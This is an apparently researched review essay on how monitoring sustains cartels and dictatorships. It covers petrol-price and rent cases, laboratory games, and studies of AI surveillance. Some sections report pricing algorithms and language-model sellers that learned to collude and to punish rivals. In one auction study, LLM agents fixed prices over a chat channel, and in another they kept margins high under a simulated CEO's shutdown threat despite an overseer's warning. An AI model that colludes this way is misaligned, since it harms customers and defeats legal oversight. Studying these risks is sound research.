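The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission alleged in court in August 2014 that Informed Sources helped five retailers in Melbourne coordinate their prices. Under the settlement, Coles left the platform in April 2016. The commission expected this to increase competition, but Byrne, de Roos and colleagues found in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (2025) that margins rose by about half.

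Coles had lost its fast access to rivals' prices, but its rivals could still track Coles's prices, because Informed Sources immediately sent people out to record them at 75 Coles stations a day, and later at 98. Everyone knew that Coles would be slow to respond to a price change. Byrne and colleagues' 2023 draft uses a simple model to show why this could raise prices. If two stations that set prices at the same moment would each end up with a margin of 8 cents, then a station that has to set its price first will choose a margin of 12 cents, and its rival will undercut it with a margin of 10 cents. Both earn more than if they had moved at the same moment, and the rival gains more.

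The data follow this pattern. Margins rose by 5.9 cents a litre at Coles and 3.4 cents at its rivals. Coles lost a third of its market share, and its daily profit rose by only 4 per cent, compared with 38 to 77 per cent for its rivals. Prices changed similarly in Sydney, where Coles also lost access. However, Coles's prices began to diverge in March, a month before its contract with Informed Sources expired. Byrne and colleagues suggest that Coles may have lost the data early, but it may also have changed its strategy deliberately. Two of the authors had worked for the commission on the case, and a third had worked for 7-Eleven, one of the retailers.

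This result suggests that cutting off one member's access to a shared monitor can backfire if the others keep theirs. It doesn't mean that collusion works better without monitoring, because four of the five retailers could still see nearly everything.

### Software that carries out an agreement

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) set out its current view of pricing software in *AI and collusion* (March 2026). It distinguishes four cases: software that carries out an existing agreement, a shared program or data hub that passes information between competitors, programs that respond to each other predictably, and AI systems that learn to coordinate on their own.

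In 2016 the CMA decided a case in which two online sellers of posters had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's marketplace and then used pricing software to carry out the agreement. The software could do this without anyone checking prices by hand. The CMA treats such an agreement as plainly illegal, just like one that people carry out themselves. It also says that a shared algorithm makes collusion more sustainable, though it gives no figures on how long such arrangements last. It sees no overall consensus among researchers on the wider question of whether algorithms collude.

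### Pricing algorithms at German petrol stations

German petrol stations have had to report price changes in real time since August 2013, and drivers can see the prices on websites, apps and satellite navigation systems. Software that used AI to set prices became widely available to the stations in 2017. Because stations could already see one another's prices by then, the German case helps separate the effect of seeing rivals' prices from the effect of responding to them quickly.

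In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that petrol stations' margins rose after they adopted pricing software, but only if they had local competitors. If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have benefited too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. Summarising the same research, Clark and Ershov (2023) reported that adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent on average, and by almost 40 per cent in small markets where every station adopted.

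Nobody had a list of the stations that used the software, so the researchers inferred adoption where several aspects of a station's pricing, such as the number of changes a day and the speed of response to rivals, shifted sharply within four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations met this test. A station might have adopted the software because its local market was changing, which could distort the comparison. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, assuming that decisions at headquarters don't depend on conditions at one station.

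The method is reasonable, but a station could have started to respond faster for other reasons, and the exact figures depend on the details of the test. Assad and colleagues used a slightly different test in their 2020 draft, where they counted about 30 per cent of stations as adopters and estimated that margins rose by 9 per cent on average. The difference between markets where one station adopted and markets where both did is more convincing than either average. In the draft, margins in two-station markets didn't change when only one station adopted, but rose by 38 per cent when both did.

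The draft also reports that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the algorithms. By then, each station had become more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Assad and colleagues think the algorithms learned that undercutting is unprofitable. In the earlier two-station example, the gain from a price cut falls from $35 to about $1.50 when the rival matches it within an hour.

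Alternatively, competing stations may have effectively let the same company set their prices. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems, but Assad and colleagues couldn't tell which program each station used. They also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the software companies or petrol brands.

### RealPage and American rents

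RealPage's software, which recommends rents using landlords' pooled private data, has led to a long series of lawsuits in the United States. Renters alleged that landlords and RealPage had conspired to raise rents. The antitrust scholar Hovenkamp thinks the crucial point is that the landlords agreed to charge what the software recommended, knowing their competitors were using it too. He argues that sharing data through an outside company is often legal, but committing to charge the prices it recommends amounts to price-fixing.

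The landlords may not have firmly committed to following RealPage's recommendations, which Byrne describes as non-binding. In a similar case about hotels, a federal appeals court found no unlawful agreement, because hotels didn't have to follow the recommendations, although they usually did. Hovenkamp thinks that ruling was wrong.

Some landlords also seem to have coordinated directly. In July 2026 the Justice Department settled with the property manager Willow Bridge. According to the department, Willow Bridge and other landlords had discussed rents, pricing strategies and the settings they used in RealPage's software. If so, the software may have added to ordinary collusion rather than replaced it.

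The renters' class action ended in a settlement of nearly $360 million, which a federal court has approved (Strupp, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, 2026). The settling defendants also agreed to change their business practices. They deny all wrongdoing, and the court never decided who was right, according to the official settlement website (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*).

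RealPage has settled with the Justice Department and argues that the settlement leaves the states nothing to sue over. The states have asked the court to reject that argument, as Law360 reports in *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The District of Columbia has its own case against RealPage and several landlords, but a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

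The case is weaker evidence of an effect on rents than its size suggests. Byrne told a workshop that research has linked RealPage to rents higher than competition could explain, but he didn't quantify the difference. The settlement isn't an estimate of the overcharge either, since both sides gave something up to avoid the risk of a trial. Higher rents could also partly reflect better forecasts of demand, which would help even a landlord with no competitors. Comparing landlords with and without local competitors would be a good test of this, since the same comparison among German petrol sellers helped to rule out that explanation there.

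### How long the higher prices lasted

These cases give fairly good evidence that firms can charge more when they see or respond to each other's prices faster, at least where buyers pay little attention. They give much weaker evidence on whether collusion lasts longer. The table shows how soon margins or prices rose in the five natural experiments with a clear starting date, and how long researchers could track them afterwards.

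| Market | Delay before the rise | Time followed after the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Danish concrete, 1994 | About 3 months | 16 months |
| Chilean petrol, 2012 | A few months at most | Up to 21 months |
| Perth petrol, 2001 | 9 years | Almost 5 years |
| Melbourne petrol, 2016 | Almost none | Almost 3 years |
| German petrol, 2017 | About 1 year | About 6 months |

In four of these markets, prices were still elevated when the data ended. In Melbourne, the pattern that followed Coles's exit lasted until early 2019, when two of the retailers went through major ownership changes. Added together, the markets had about 11 years of higher prices, with one recorded ending. If ordinary cartels last five years on average and face a constant risk of ending, we would expect about two breakups over that period, but the chance of seeing one or none would still be about a third. The record is therefore too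 short to show whether better information made these arrangements last unusually long.

In the one study that measured duration directly, however, Igor Goncharov and Caspar David Peter found that international cartels became less stable when their members had to publish more detailed financial statements. *Greater Disclosure Harms Cartels*, their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that fuller disclosure made a firm up to 84 per cent more likely to leave its cartel in the next year. If the risk of a whole cartel ending rose by that much, the average life of 8.1 years in Levenstein and Suslow's sample would fall to about 4.4 years.

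Goncharov and Peter argue that clearer accounts break up cartels by helping members discover that others have cheated. In support, they find that the effect appears where members had more reason to cheat. Stigler's argument implies the opposite, since members who expect to be caught shouldn't cheat. Both could be right about different kinds of information. Annual accounts appear long after the sales they describe and usually combine many products, so they may reveal old cheating without doing much to deter new cheating. They also reach investors, customers and antitrust authorities, any of whom might act against a cartel. An AI monitor that checked invoices every day and reported only to members would differ in both respects, so the finding is a poor guide to its effects.

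## Laboratory experiments with people and with AI agents

An experimenter can change what players know about each other without changing anything else, which is hard to do with real cartels or markets. In most of these experiments, two people play a repeated game in which both do well if they cooperate, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. A computer ends each game at random, for example with a 10 per cent chance after every round, to imitate a relationship with no fixed end.

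This design leaves out most of what ended real cartels. Players can't quit the game or use force, no newcomer can take their customers, and nobody risks prison. They play for an hour or two, while Melbourne's petrol retailers took about five years to reach a stable arrangement. The experimenter also decides how long each game lasts. Experiments can therefore show how much people cooperate under different kinds of monitoring, but not how much longer a coalition would survive.

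### Noisy signals

Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, had 240 students play such a game. Each player earned 25 points per round if both cooperated and 16 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 28 and the other player earned 15. In most versions, players couldn't see each other's choices. Both saw the same number, which varied randomly around an average of 20 if both had cooperated and 18 if one had defected. At medium noise, the number typically differed from its average by almost six points, so a single defection was easy to miss.

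The table shows average earnings on a scale from 0 (both players always defect) to 100 (both always cooperate). The middle column shows the most that self-interested players could earn, according to the theory.

| Signal | Theoretical maximum | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 100 | 85 |
| Low noise | 95 | 77 |
| Medium noise | 49 | 70 |
| High noise | 0 | 47 |
| No signal | 0 | 27 |
| No noise, but a new partner every round | 0 | 42 |

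Better signals clearly helped, consistent with Kandori's theorem. But going from high noise to none raised the score by only 38 points, while the theoretical maximum rose by 100. People cooperated even when it was pointless in theory, and cooperated less than fully when monitoring was perfect. Firms might follow the theory more closely, since Aoyagi and Fréchette chose payoffs that encourage cooperation. As players gained experience over successive games, cooperation rose where it was sustainable in theory and fell where it wasn't.

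*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) compared three kinds of monitoring in a later experiment with 206 people. Under perfect monitoring, players saw what their partner had done. In the other two versions, players received a report on their partner that was wrong one time in ten. Under public monitoring, both players saw both reports, so each knew what the other had been told. Under private monitoring, each player saw only the report on their partner. Average payoffs were the same in all three versions.

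| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperation by players who had just cooperated but received a bad report | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Estimated share of players with lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |

Theorists expect cooperation to be hardest under private monitoring, because players don't know what their partners have been told about them. In this experiment, people cooperated as often under private monitoring as under perfect monitoring. They cooperated most under public monitoring, even though a tenth of the reports were wrong.

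They managed this by overlooking some bad reports. When two players both cooperated, there was a 19 per cent chance each round that at least one report would be wrong. If players had stopped cooperating for good after the first bad report, cooperation would have lasted about five rounds on average. Under perfect monitoring, where every bad report was true, players were less forgiving of a single defection.

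Small amounts of noise lowered cooperation in the 2009 experiment but raised it in the 2015 one. One possible reason is that the number in the earlier experiment didn't show who had defected, while the reports in the later one were about a particular player. This suggests that a cartel may gain little from replacing a fairly accurate monitor with a perfect one, as long as the monitor can identify the cheat and members already ignore doubtful cases.

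Detection lags have less experimental evidence. Aoyagi and Fréchette mention a 1999 experiment by Cason and Khan in which people contributed to a common fund. Delaying information about others' contributions did not significantly change how much people gave.

### Monitoring without an agreement

Monitoring might matter more in groups, where a defector can move on to someone who hasn't heard about the defection. In experiments by Duffy and Ochs, which Aoyagi and colleagues review, people learned to cooperate when they kept the same partner, but not when they changed partners every round within groups of six or 14.

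In *Monitoring institutions in indefinitely repeated games*, Camera and Casari (2018) tested whether records of past conduct would solve this problem. They put 120 students into groups of four and randomly paired the members of each group every round. One member of each pair could keep a good, which gave both players 8 points, or give it to the other, which left the giver with 2 points and the receiver with 20. Players didn't know who they were paired with and couldn't talk.

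One version of the game had no records. In another, receivers could pay 1 point to report truthfully what the giver had done, and later givers could read these reports for free. In a third, givers could pay 1 point to see what the receiver had done as a giver in the previous six rounds.

| | Cooperation | Use of monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| No records | 48% | – |
| Paying to report | 37.5% | 24.5% of opportunities |
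| Paying to look | 49% | 12% of opportunities |

Paying to check made no difference to cooperation, and paying to report made it significantly worse. Camera and Casari describe monitoring as heavily used, but players passed up most of their chances to use it. Each report or check cost 1 point, while a gift added 6 points to the pair's total, so players might have used free AI monitoring more. Cost isn't the whole explanation, though, because players did respond to what they learned. Givers who saw that a receiver had mostly cooperated were about 42 percentage points more likely to give.

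The groups lacked a shared plan for using the information. The cheapest way to support cooperation would have been to report only defections, but players reported 33 per cent of gifts and 16 per cent of defections. The records also didn't show why someone had defected, so a player who had refused to give as a punishment looked the same as a cheat. In theory, the groups could have cooperated fully without any records if everyone had agreed to stop giving once anyone defected.

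The petrol stations in Perth had much the same problem. They saw all their rivals' prices for eight years before they coordinated. Cartel members who meet can decide what counts as cheating and how to respond, so this experiment is better evidence about tacit collusion than about organised cartels. It also suggests that an AI system that proposed rules to the members could help them more than one that only kept records.

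### Pricing programs that learned to punish

Calvano and three co-authors published the best-known simulations of software that learns to collude in 2020. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program finds out by trial and error which price pays best in each situation. The situation consists of what the program remembers, such as both sellers' most recent prices. The program keeps a score for every price in every situation, and after charging a price, it updates the score. With typical settings, the rule is

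new score = 0.85 × old score + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best score in the new situation).

Here 0.95 is the discount factor, and 0.15 sets how fast the program learns. A price cut that wins customers today can still get a low score if it leads to situations where the rival also charges low prices.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes pricing programs that learned to charge more than the competitive price without being told to collude. They also learned to punish price cuts with low prices of their own, then gradually ease off over several periods. In 2021 Calvano and colleagues found that such programs could still collude in a market like Green and Porter's, where hidden changes in demand make it hard to tell whether a rival has cheated.

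Critics doubt that punishment explains the high prices. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025) cites simulations by Lambin in which Q-learning programs reached similar prices even though they had no memory of past prices and so couldn't have detected or punished a price cut. If high prices arise from the way these programs learn, better monitoring isn't needed to sustain them.

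Ye's simulations suggest that the role of memory depends on patience. Two programs saw whether demand was high or low before setting their prices. With a high discount factor, they charged more in booms and could do so without memory of past prices. With a lower discount factor, they charged less in booms than in downturns, as Rotemberg and Saloner's model predicts for less patient firms. When Ye removed the less patient programs' memory of past prices, every simulation ended at the competitive price. So these programs needed monitoring only when they gave less weight to the future, which is also when a cartel must detect cheating quickly.

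The results also depend on how long the programs train. In many Q-learning studies, training ends only when the program's preferred price in every situation has stayed the same for 100,000 periods. At one price change an hour, that would take more than 11 years. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven other standard learning programs in a market for identical products. After ten million periods, prices had fallen to about the competitive level in 25 of the 28 pairings. But the programs that didn't use rivals' prices to work out what other prices would have earned typically took about 600,000 periods to reach that level, or 68 years at one change an hour. With a shorter simulation, researchers could mistake slow learning for stable collusion. In either case, customers would pay too much in the meantime.

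### Language models as sellers

Large language models don't need this training, because they have already learned from huge amounts of text. Fish and colleagues had two of them set prices for competing firms. The instructions told each model to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion or punishment. The models received both firms' past prices but couldn't communicate, and they weren't told that their competitor was also a computer. They quickly reached prices above the competitive level.

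Small changes in the instructions had a large effect on prices and profits. When the instructions repeated that long-run profit mattered, profits came close to those of a monopolist. When they mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

The first version of the instructions also led the models to write more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to an earlier point in a simulation and replaced a model's written reasoning with a passage from another run about avoiding price wars. The model then set much higher prices. The models' prices also followed a pattern of punishment that faded over several periods, as the Q-learning programs' prices had. In the paper's August 2026 version, the main results also hold for a newer model, GPT-5.2.

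Researchers disagree about whether such collusion survives when the sellers use different software. Fish and colleagues found that it does. But Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that prices were 22 per cent above the competitive level when two copies of the same language model competed, but only 2 to 8 per cent when one competed with a Q-learning program. Pairing a larger language model with a smaller one barely lowered prices; the larger model kept its price steady, and the smaller one learned to follow.

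Keppo and colleagues also report that adding sellers breaks up collusion. Prices were 36 per cent above the competitive level with three sellers, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. However, all three percentages are measured against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. According to the paper's demand formula, five competing sellers would charge about $1.31, so the five models' price of about $1.51 was 15 per cent above the competitive level. The three models charged $2.00, the same price that a monopolist who owned all three firms would charge, whereas three competing sellers would charge $1.37.

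### Hiding rivals' prices from the models

Keppo and colleagues also tested monitoring directly. In their model, a seller can sustain collusion if its discount factor is at least G/(G + rL), where G is what it gains by undercutting once, L is what it loses in each period of punishment, and r is the chance that the rival notices the undercutting. If G and L are equal, the seller needs a discount factor of at least 0.5 when the rival always notices, and 0.91 when the rival notices one cut in ten.

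In the experiment, two copies of a DeepSeek model that received each other's past prices settled at about $1.80, close to the monopoly price of $1.92. When one copy no longer received its rival's prices, the average fell to about $1.58, 7 per cent above the competitive level. In a typical run, the copy without the data stayed at $1.60 despite its rival's attempts to raise prices, and the rival then undercut it.

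In Melbourne, by contrast, Coles charged more after losing quick access to competitors' prices, and margins rose. So taking data away from one seller can have opposite effects, depending on how that seller responds.

With another model, GPT-5-mini, prices fell by about as much, but from a higher starting point. They were 57 per cent above the competitive level when both sellers had the data and 42 per cent above it when only one did. Both prices were higher than a monopolist would charge. Under the paper's demand formula, the sellers' joint profit was about 7 per cent above the competitive level when both had the data and about 43 per cent above it when only one did. Less monitoring seems to have raised these sellers' profit by keeping their prices closer to the monopoly level. An instruction to avoid collusion brought the price down almost to cost, but a cartel would have no reason to give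 it.

Bichler and colleagues hid each AI seller's prices from the other in a market where the two otherwise charged about as much as a monopolist. This roughly halved the gap between their prices and the competitive level. Replacing the detailed price history with a summary had a similar effect, and doing both lowered prices further. Each result comes from only five runs, which varied widely.

Hiding prices worked less well when the two sellers used the models in different ways. In one run, a seller that couldn't see its rival's prices worked out from its own sales that it could charge more. Prices averaged 0.26, compared with 0.36 when both sellers saw everything and at most about 0.13 under competition. The seller that couldn't see its rival's prices earned 71 per cent of the profit.

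Monitoring didn't always lead to punishment either. In the run where both sellers saw everything, one charged the highest possible price in each of the last 100 periods. The other slightly undercut it in a third of those periods and took most of the profit, but the first never retaliated. These are single runs, so they show only that such outcomes are possible.

### Auctions with a chat channel

These experiments are closer to a real cartel when the models can talk to each other. The forum post *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes auctions with three buyers and three sellers, all of them language models. They were told to maximise profit over eight rounds and had an optional chat channel, with no suggestion of what to use it for. Models from every major developer used it to fix prices. Some sellers agreed on minimum prices, and others took turns getting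 the best deal.

OpenAI's o3 language model read the records and scored each game for evidence of illegal conduct. The share of games scoring at least 7 out of 10 ranged from 19 per cent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 per cent for Grok 4. These scores are rough evidence, partly because o3 was also one of the models tested. They also don't measure whether the agreements held or raised profits.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) compared auctions with and without a chat channel for sellers. Five sellers and five buyers traded for 30 rounds, and the competitive price was $90. With chat, sellers coordinated more and asked for higher prices, and the average sale price rose from $87.71 to $90.52. But their total profit fell from $613 to $451, which implies they made only about half as many sales. The profit estimates are imprecise, so chat may not have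 lowered their profit, but there is no sign that it raised it.

Agrawal and colleagues also came closest, among these experiments, to adding legal risk by telling the sellers that an overseer was reading their messages and that they would lose their trading licences if they colluded. The average price fell to $86.24. When the sellers also received a message from their chief executive threatening to shut them down if they didn't keep profit margins high, the price rose to $96.16, almost the same as with the chief executive's threat alone. Losing a licence in a simulation is very different from going to prison, so these prices are weak evidence of how human executives would weigh the same two threats.

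## Surveillance and survival in authoritarian states

Laboratory games leave out force, so researchers have to study real dictatorships to learn how surveillance affects them. The best data are about ordinary citizens rather than the generals and officials who usually remove rulers.

### How rulers and regimes fall

Svolik counted 303 rulers who lost power by unconstitutional means, leaving out natural deaths, elections and hereditary successions. Insiders removed about two-thirds of them and popular uprisings about a tenth. Another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16. The insiders weren't always soldiers, and Svolik counts Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 as a coup.

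If each of these dangers is constant and independent of the others, as in the earlier calculation for cartels, a ruler who became immune to insiders would last about three times as long before losing power in one of these ways. A ruler who instead became immune to uprisings and public pressure would last only about a quarter longer. In practice the dangers are connected, because insiders often act when crowds are already in the streets, either to save the regime or to join the winning side. Preventing protests would therefore prevent some coups too.

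Removing a ruler often leaves the regime in place. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), define a regime by the rules that determine which group supplies its leaders and influences policy. They identify 280 autocratic regimes from 1946 to 2010. The average leader lasted about seven years before being ousted, half as long as the average regime. The regime outlived the leader about half of the time. In military regimes, leaders had a 16 to 20 per cent chance of being removed each year, while the regime had about a 13 per cent chance of ending.

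Surveillance of insiders may therefore help the ruler more than the coalition. It may even shorten the regime's life if it helps the ruler break the allies' power. The median regime lasted 14 years, but the median was only eight among military regimes and personalist ones, in which one person controls policy and appointments. Personal rule may not be the cause of the shorter lifespan, since unstable countries may be more likely to produce it. Svolik notes that rulers who have subdued their allies usually lose power in some way other than being removed by them. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign invasion removed Saddam Hussein, and an uprising brought down Muammar Qaddafi.

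Personalist rulers have strong reasons to seek whatever protection they can. According to Geddes and colleagues, 69 per cent of them faced exile, prison or death after losing power, compared with 37 per cent of leaders in dominant-party regimes.

Protests have also become more dangerous to regimes. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) reports that coups ended about a third of the 198 regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, while protests ended 16 per cent. From 2001 to 2017, coups ended about 9 per cent and protests 23 per cent. Only about 40 regimes fell in those years, so those shares represent roughly four coups and nine protests. *The Foreign Policy Essay* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz) attributes part of the decline in coups to changes in Western foreign policy after the Cold War. Better surveillance of insiders could also have contributed, but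 these counts can't show whether it did.

### Arrests in place of welfare

Minxin Pei, a political scientist who studies China, uses "preventive repression" to mean action a government takes before anyone protests. In *The Sentinel State*, which he discussed with Cheung (2024), Pei argues that Chinese surveillance depends less on facial recognition and satellite tracking than on the people who run it. A commentary from CNAS (2020), a research organisation in Washington, puts more weight on the technology, arguing that software lets rulers match the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, with far fewer resources. A model described in Political Violence at a Glance's *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (2022) predicts that preventive repression will become more common as the technology advances.

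In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) explains why surveillance might change how a government treats its citizens. Dictators don't know who their most radical opponents are, because people who fear punishment hide their views. Many dictators therefore spend money on welfare and public services for everyone. This doesn't win over the radicals, but it satisfies more moderate opponents, and without them the radicals can't organise a large protest.

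In an invented example, a county has 10,000 residents, of whom 100 are radicals. The government can either spend $100,000 on welfare, which is $10 per resident, or detain the radicals at $500 per arrest. If only one arrest in ten catches a radical, catching all of them takes 1,000 arrests and costs $500,000, so welfare is cheaper. If surveillance raises the share to nine in ten, catching them takes about 111 arrests and costs about $56,000, so the government can save money by cutting welfare.

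Xu tested this theory using the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police surveillance system. The first phase, completed in 2005, connected population databases to identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner bought a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. A later phase added street cameras in pilot counties, in waves that took effect in 2008, 2010 and 2012.

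Counties got these systems at different times, so Xu compared changes in counties with a completed system to changes over the same years in counties without one. The data cover about 2,860 counties and include public spending from 1994 to 2007 and 4,531 political detentions from 2006 to 2017. Counties with completed systems detained more activists, spent more on police, prosecutors and courts, and spent less on welfare, agriculture and other public goods.

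The evidence on detentions is stronger than the evidence on spending. The roughly 660 counties that piloted the cameras were spread fairly evenly across all 31 provinces, and Xu found no link between earlier political arrests and a county's selection. In the spending comparison, the early finishers were in about 40 prefectures that the ministry had praised for their work, where the police may have been unusually ambitious anyway. The spending data also end only two years after completion. Xu used several statistical methods to account for such differences and reached the same conclusions. But the list of detentions is incomplete and averages only about 1.5 per county over 12 years.

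Anita Gohdes reaches a related conclusion in *Repression in the Digital Age*. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary, monitoring the internet lets security forces choose their targets, while shutting it down is associated with larger and less selective violence. A ruler who relies on monitoring to decide whom to arrest therefore has to leave people some freedom to communicate.

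### Facial recognition and later protests

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined news reports of unrest in China with records of government contracts, and found that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest. To test whether the technology curbed unrest, they used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology.

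This design deals with the main problem in such research, which is that governments buy surveillance where they expect trouble. The places that bought the most may still have differed in other ways, such as how aggressively they policed. But the study is better evidence that AI can suppress protest than a simple comparison of places with and without cameras.

The companies that won these contracts also went on to develop more new software, including products for commercial customers. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, describe how this could become self-reinforcing. Governments give surveillance data to AI companies, the companies use the data to build better systems, and those systems collect better data.

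Bencherif's *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* cites a March 2026 study by the Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network, which found that 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on AI-powered surveillance. Chinese companies and banks supplied or financed much of it. The researchers found little evidence that the surveillance cameras reduced crime. They also found that the cameras were clustered in neighbourhoods where opposition parties organised or people had protested.

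### Does digital repression keep regimes in power?

Preventing protests doesn't necessarily make a regime last longer. Frantz and colleagues tested whether six government practices affected protests and regime survival in dictatorships from 2001 to 2017. They combined experts' ratings of these practices into one index: monitoring, censoring and shutting down social media, filtering and shutting down the internet, and creating state-controlled social media platforms.

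When a dictatorship's digital repression score rose by one unit, slightly more than the typical difference between observations, the chance of a protest in the following year, which averaged 58 per cent, fell by 4 to 6 percentage points. Governments that increased digital repression also used more torture and political killing, so digital repression seems to have supported violent repression rather than replaced it. In Egypt, for example, the government installed spyware on dissidents' phones and used the information to arrest at least 33 opposition figures.

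The results for survival are mixed. When Frantz and colleagues compared different regimes, those scoring one unit higher on digital repression had a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, against an average of 3.7 per cent. If this effect were causal and lasted, it would extend a regime's expected life from 27 years to about 42. But the difference wasn't statistically significant when they used two more common methods. When they followed the same regimes over time, changes in digital repression made almost no difference to the risk of collapse.

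The comparison over time is the better test of cause and effect because it removes lasting differences between countries. China and Saudi Arabia, for instance, had durable regimes long before they had social media to monitor. But only 41 regimes collapsed during the study, so a moderate effect would be hard to detect. The index also measures AI surveillance poorly, because only one of its six components concerns monitoring and the data end in 2017.

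### East Germany in 1989

Extraordinarily dense surveillance did not keep the East German regime in power, and it lost control of the country within a few weeks in the autumn of 1989. Frantz and colleagues cite an estimate of one Stasi spy for every 66 citizens, which implies about 250,000 spies in a country of just over 16 million people. The historian Jens Gieseke gives a lower figure of one collaborator for every 80 to 160 inhabitants, depending on the region.

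The economist Timur Kuran attributed the suddenness to what he called preference falsification, in which people publicly support a regime they privately dislike. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be protesting before they will join. Suppose that in a group of ten, one person has a threshold of 0, two have a threshold of 2, and the other seven have thresholds of 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Only one person protests, and the regime looks secure. If one of the people with a threshold of 2 becomes slightly braver and their threshold drops to 1, they join the first protester. That brings in the other person with a threshold of 2, and each new protester brings in the next until all ten are protesting.

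A revolution can happen without anyone's private opinion of the regime changing much. The participants may be as surprised as the police. Kuran cites a survey taken a few months after the Berlin Wall opened, in which 76 per cent of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

Events that autumn fit this account. In September Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans, and thousands left for the West. Others began to march in Leipzig on Monday evenings. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched and the security forces held back, which showed everyone that joining the next march would be safer. The Wall opened a month later.

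An AI monitor that read everyone's private messages might have measured hidden discontent better than the Stasi's informers. It might also have shown that small changes in people's courage could have large effects. But by October 1989, East Germany's leaders could see the crowds for themselves. They had to decide whether to use force, and better information about the marchers wouldn't have made soldiers more willing to shoot or Moscow more willing to help.

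The loss of Soviet military support probably explains more of East Germany's collapse than any failure of surveillance. Soviet tanks had crushed an uprising there in 1953, but in 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev kept Soviet troops in their barracks. Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe within months of one another, although their secret police forces differed greatly in size. Geddes and colleagues count 16 communist countries in 1988 and find that the old regime survived in only five: China, Cuba, Laos, North Korea and Vietnam. None of these had depended on a Soviet army of occupation. Soviet backing can't be the whole explanation, though, because Albania had broken with Moscow in the 1960s and its communists still lost power soon after 1989.

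The Stasi also failed to protect the ruler from insiders. On 17 October 1989, members of the Politburo, the party's leading committee, forced out Erich Honecker, who had led East Germany since 1971. Erich Mielke, who as head of the Stasi controlled the most intensive monitoring system in Europe, joined them. Removing Honecker didn't save the regime, and his successor, Egon Krenz, lasted less than two months.

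Stasi surveillance did lasting damage to East German society. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared neighbouring counties on either side of internal administrative borders, where the density of informers differed because regional Stasi offices operated differently. After reunification, people in more heavily monitored counties trusted one another and public institutions less, earned less and faced more unemployment. Such distrust would have made it harder to build a secret opposition organisation, as the Stasi intended, but people could join the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig without belonging to one.

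### Watching officials

There is little evidence on the surveillance of insiders, and most of it comes from China and concerns corruption or poor performance rather than plots. Frantz and colleagues note that digital tools can help a ruler watch subordinates, but their index does not measure this. Rulers also have good reason to keep such systems secret.

The best-known example is an AI system called Zero Trust, which the *South China Morning Post* described in 2019. According to the newspaper, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's disciplinary bodies developed it to search more than 150 government databases for signs of corruption. They had tested it since 2012 in about 30 counties and cities, covering roughly 1 per cent of the country, and it had helped catch more than 8,700 officials. It could not explain its conclusions well, so people had to investigate each case.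 Several local governments had switched it off, and a researcher on the project suggested that officials might not be comfortable with the technology.

This single newspaper account can't show whether the system made the regime safer. An official who steals from a road-building fund isn't necessarily disloyal. In many regimes, the chance to steal is part of what allies receive for their support, so a system that eliminated corruption would sharply cut the ruling coalition's pay. But if local governments could switch off a system that the central party had helped build, a ruler can't assume that powerful insiders will accept being watched.

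*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu, 2022) examines whether machines can keep officials honest. When Chinese air pollution monitoring stations began to report their readings automatically, recorded levels of fine dust immediately rose by 35 per cent and stayed higher, which suggests that people had been altering the figures. Automation worked here because the central government knew exactly what it wanted to measure. Disloyalty is much harder to define, and no instrument can detect it directly.

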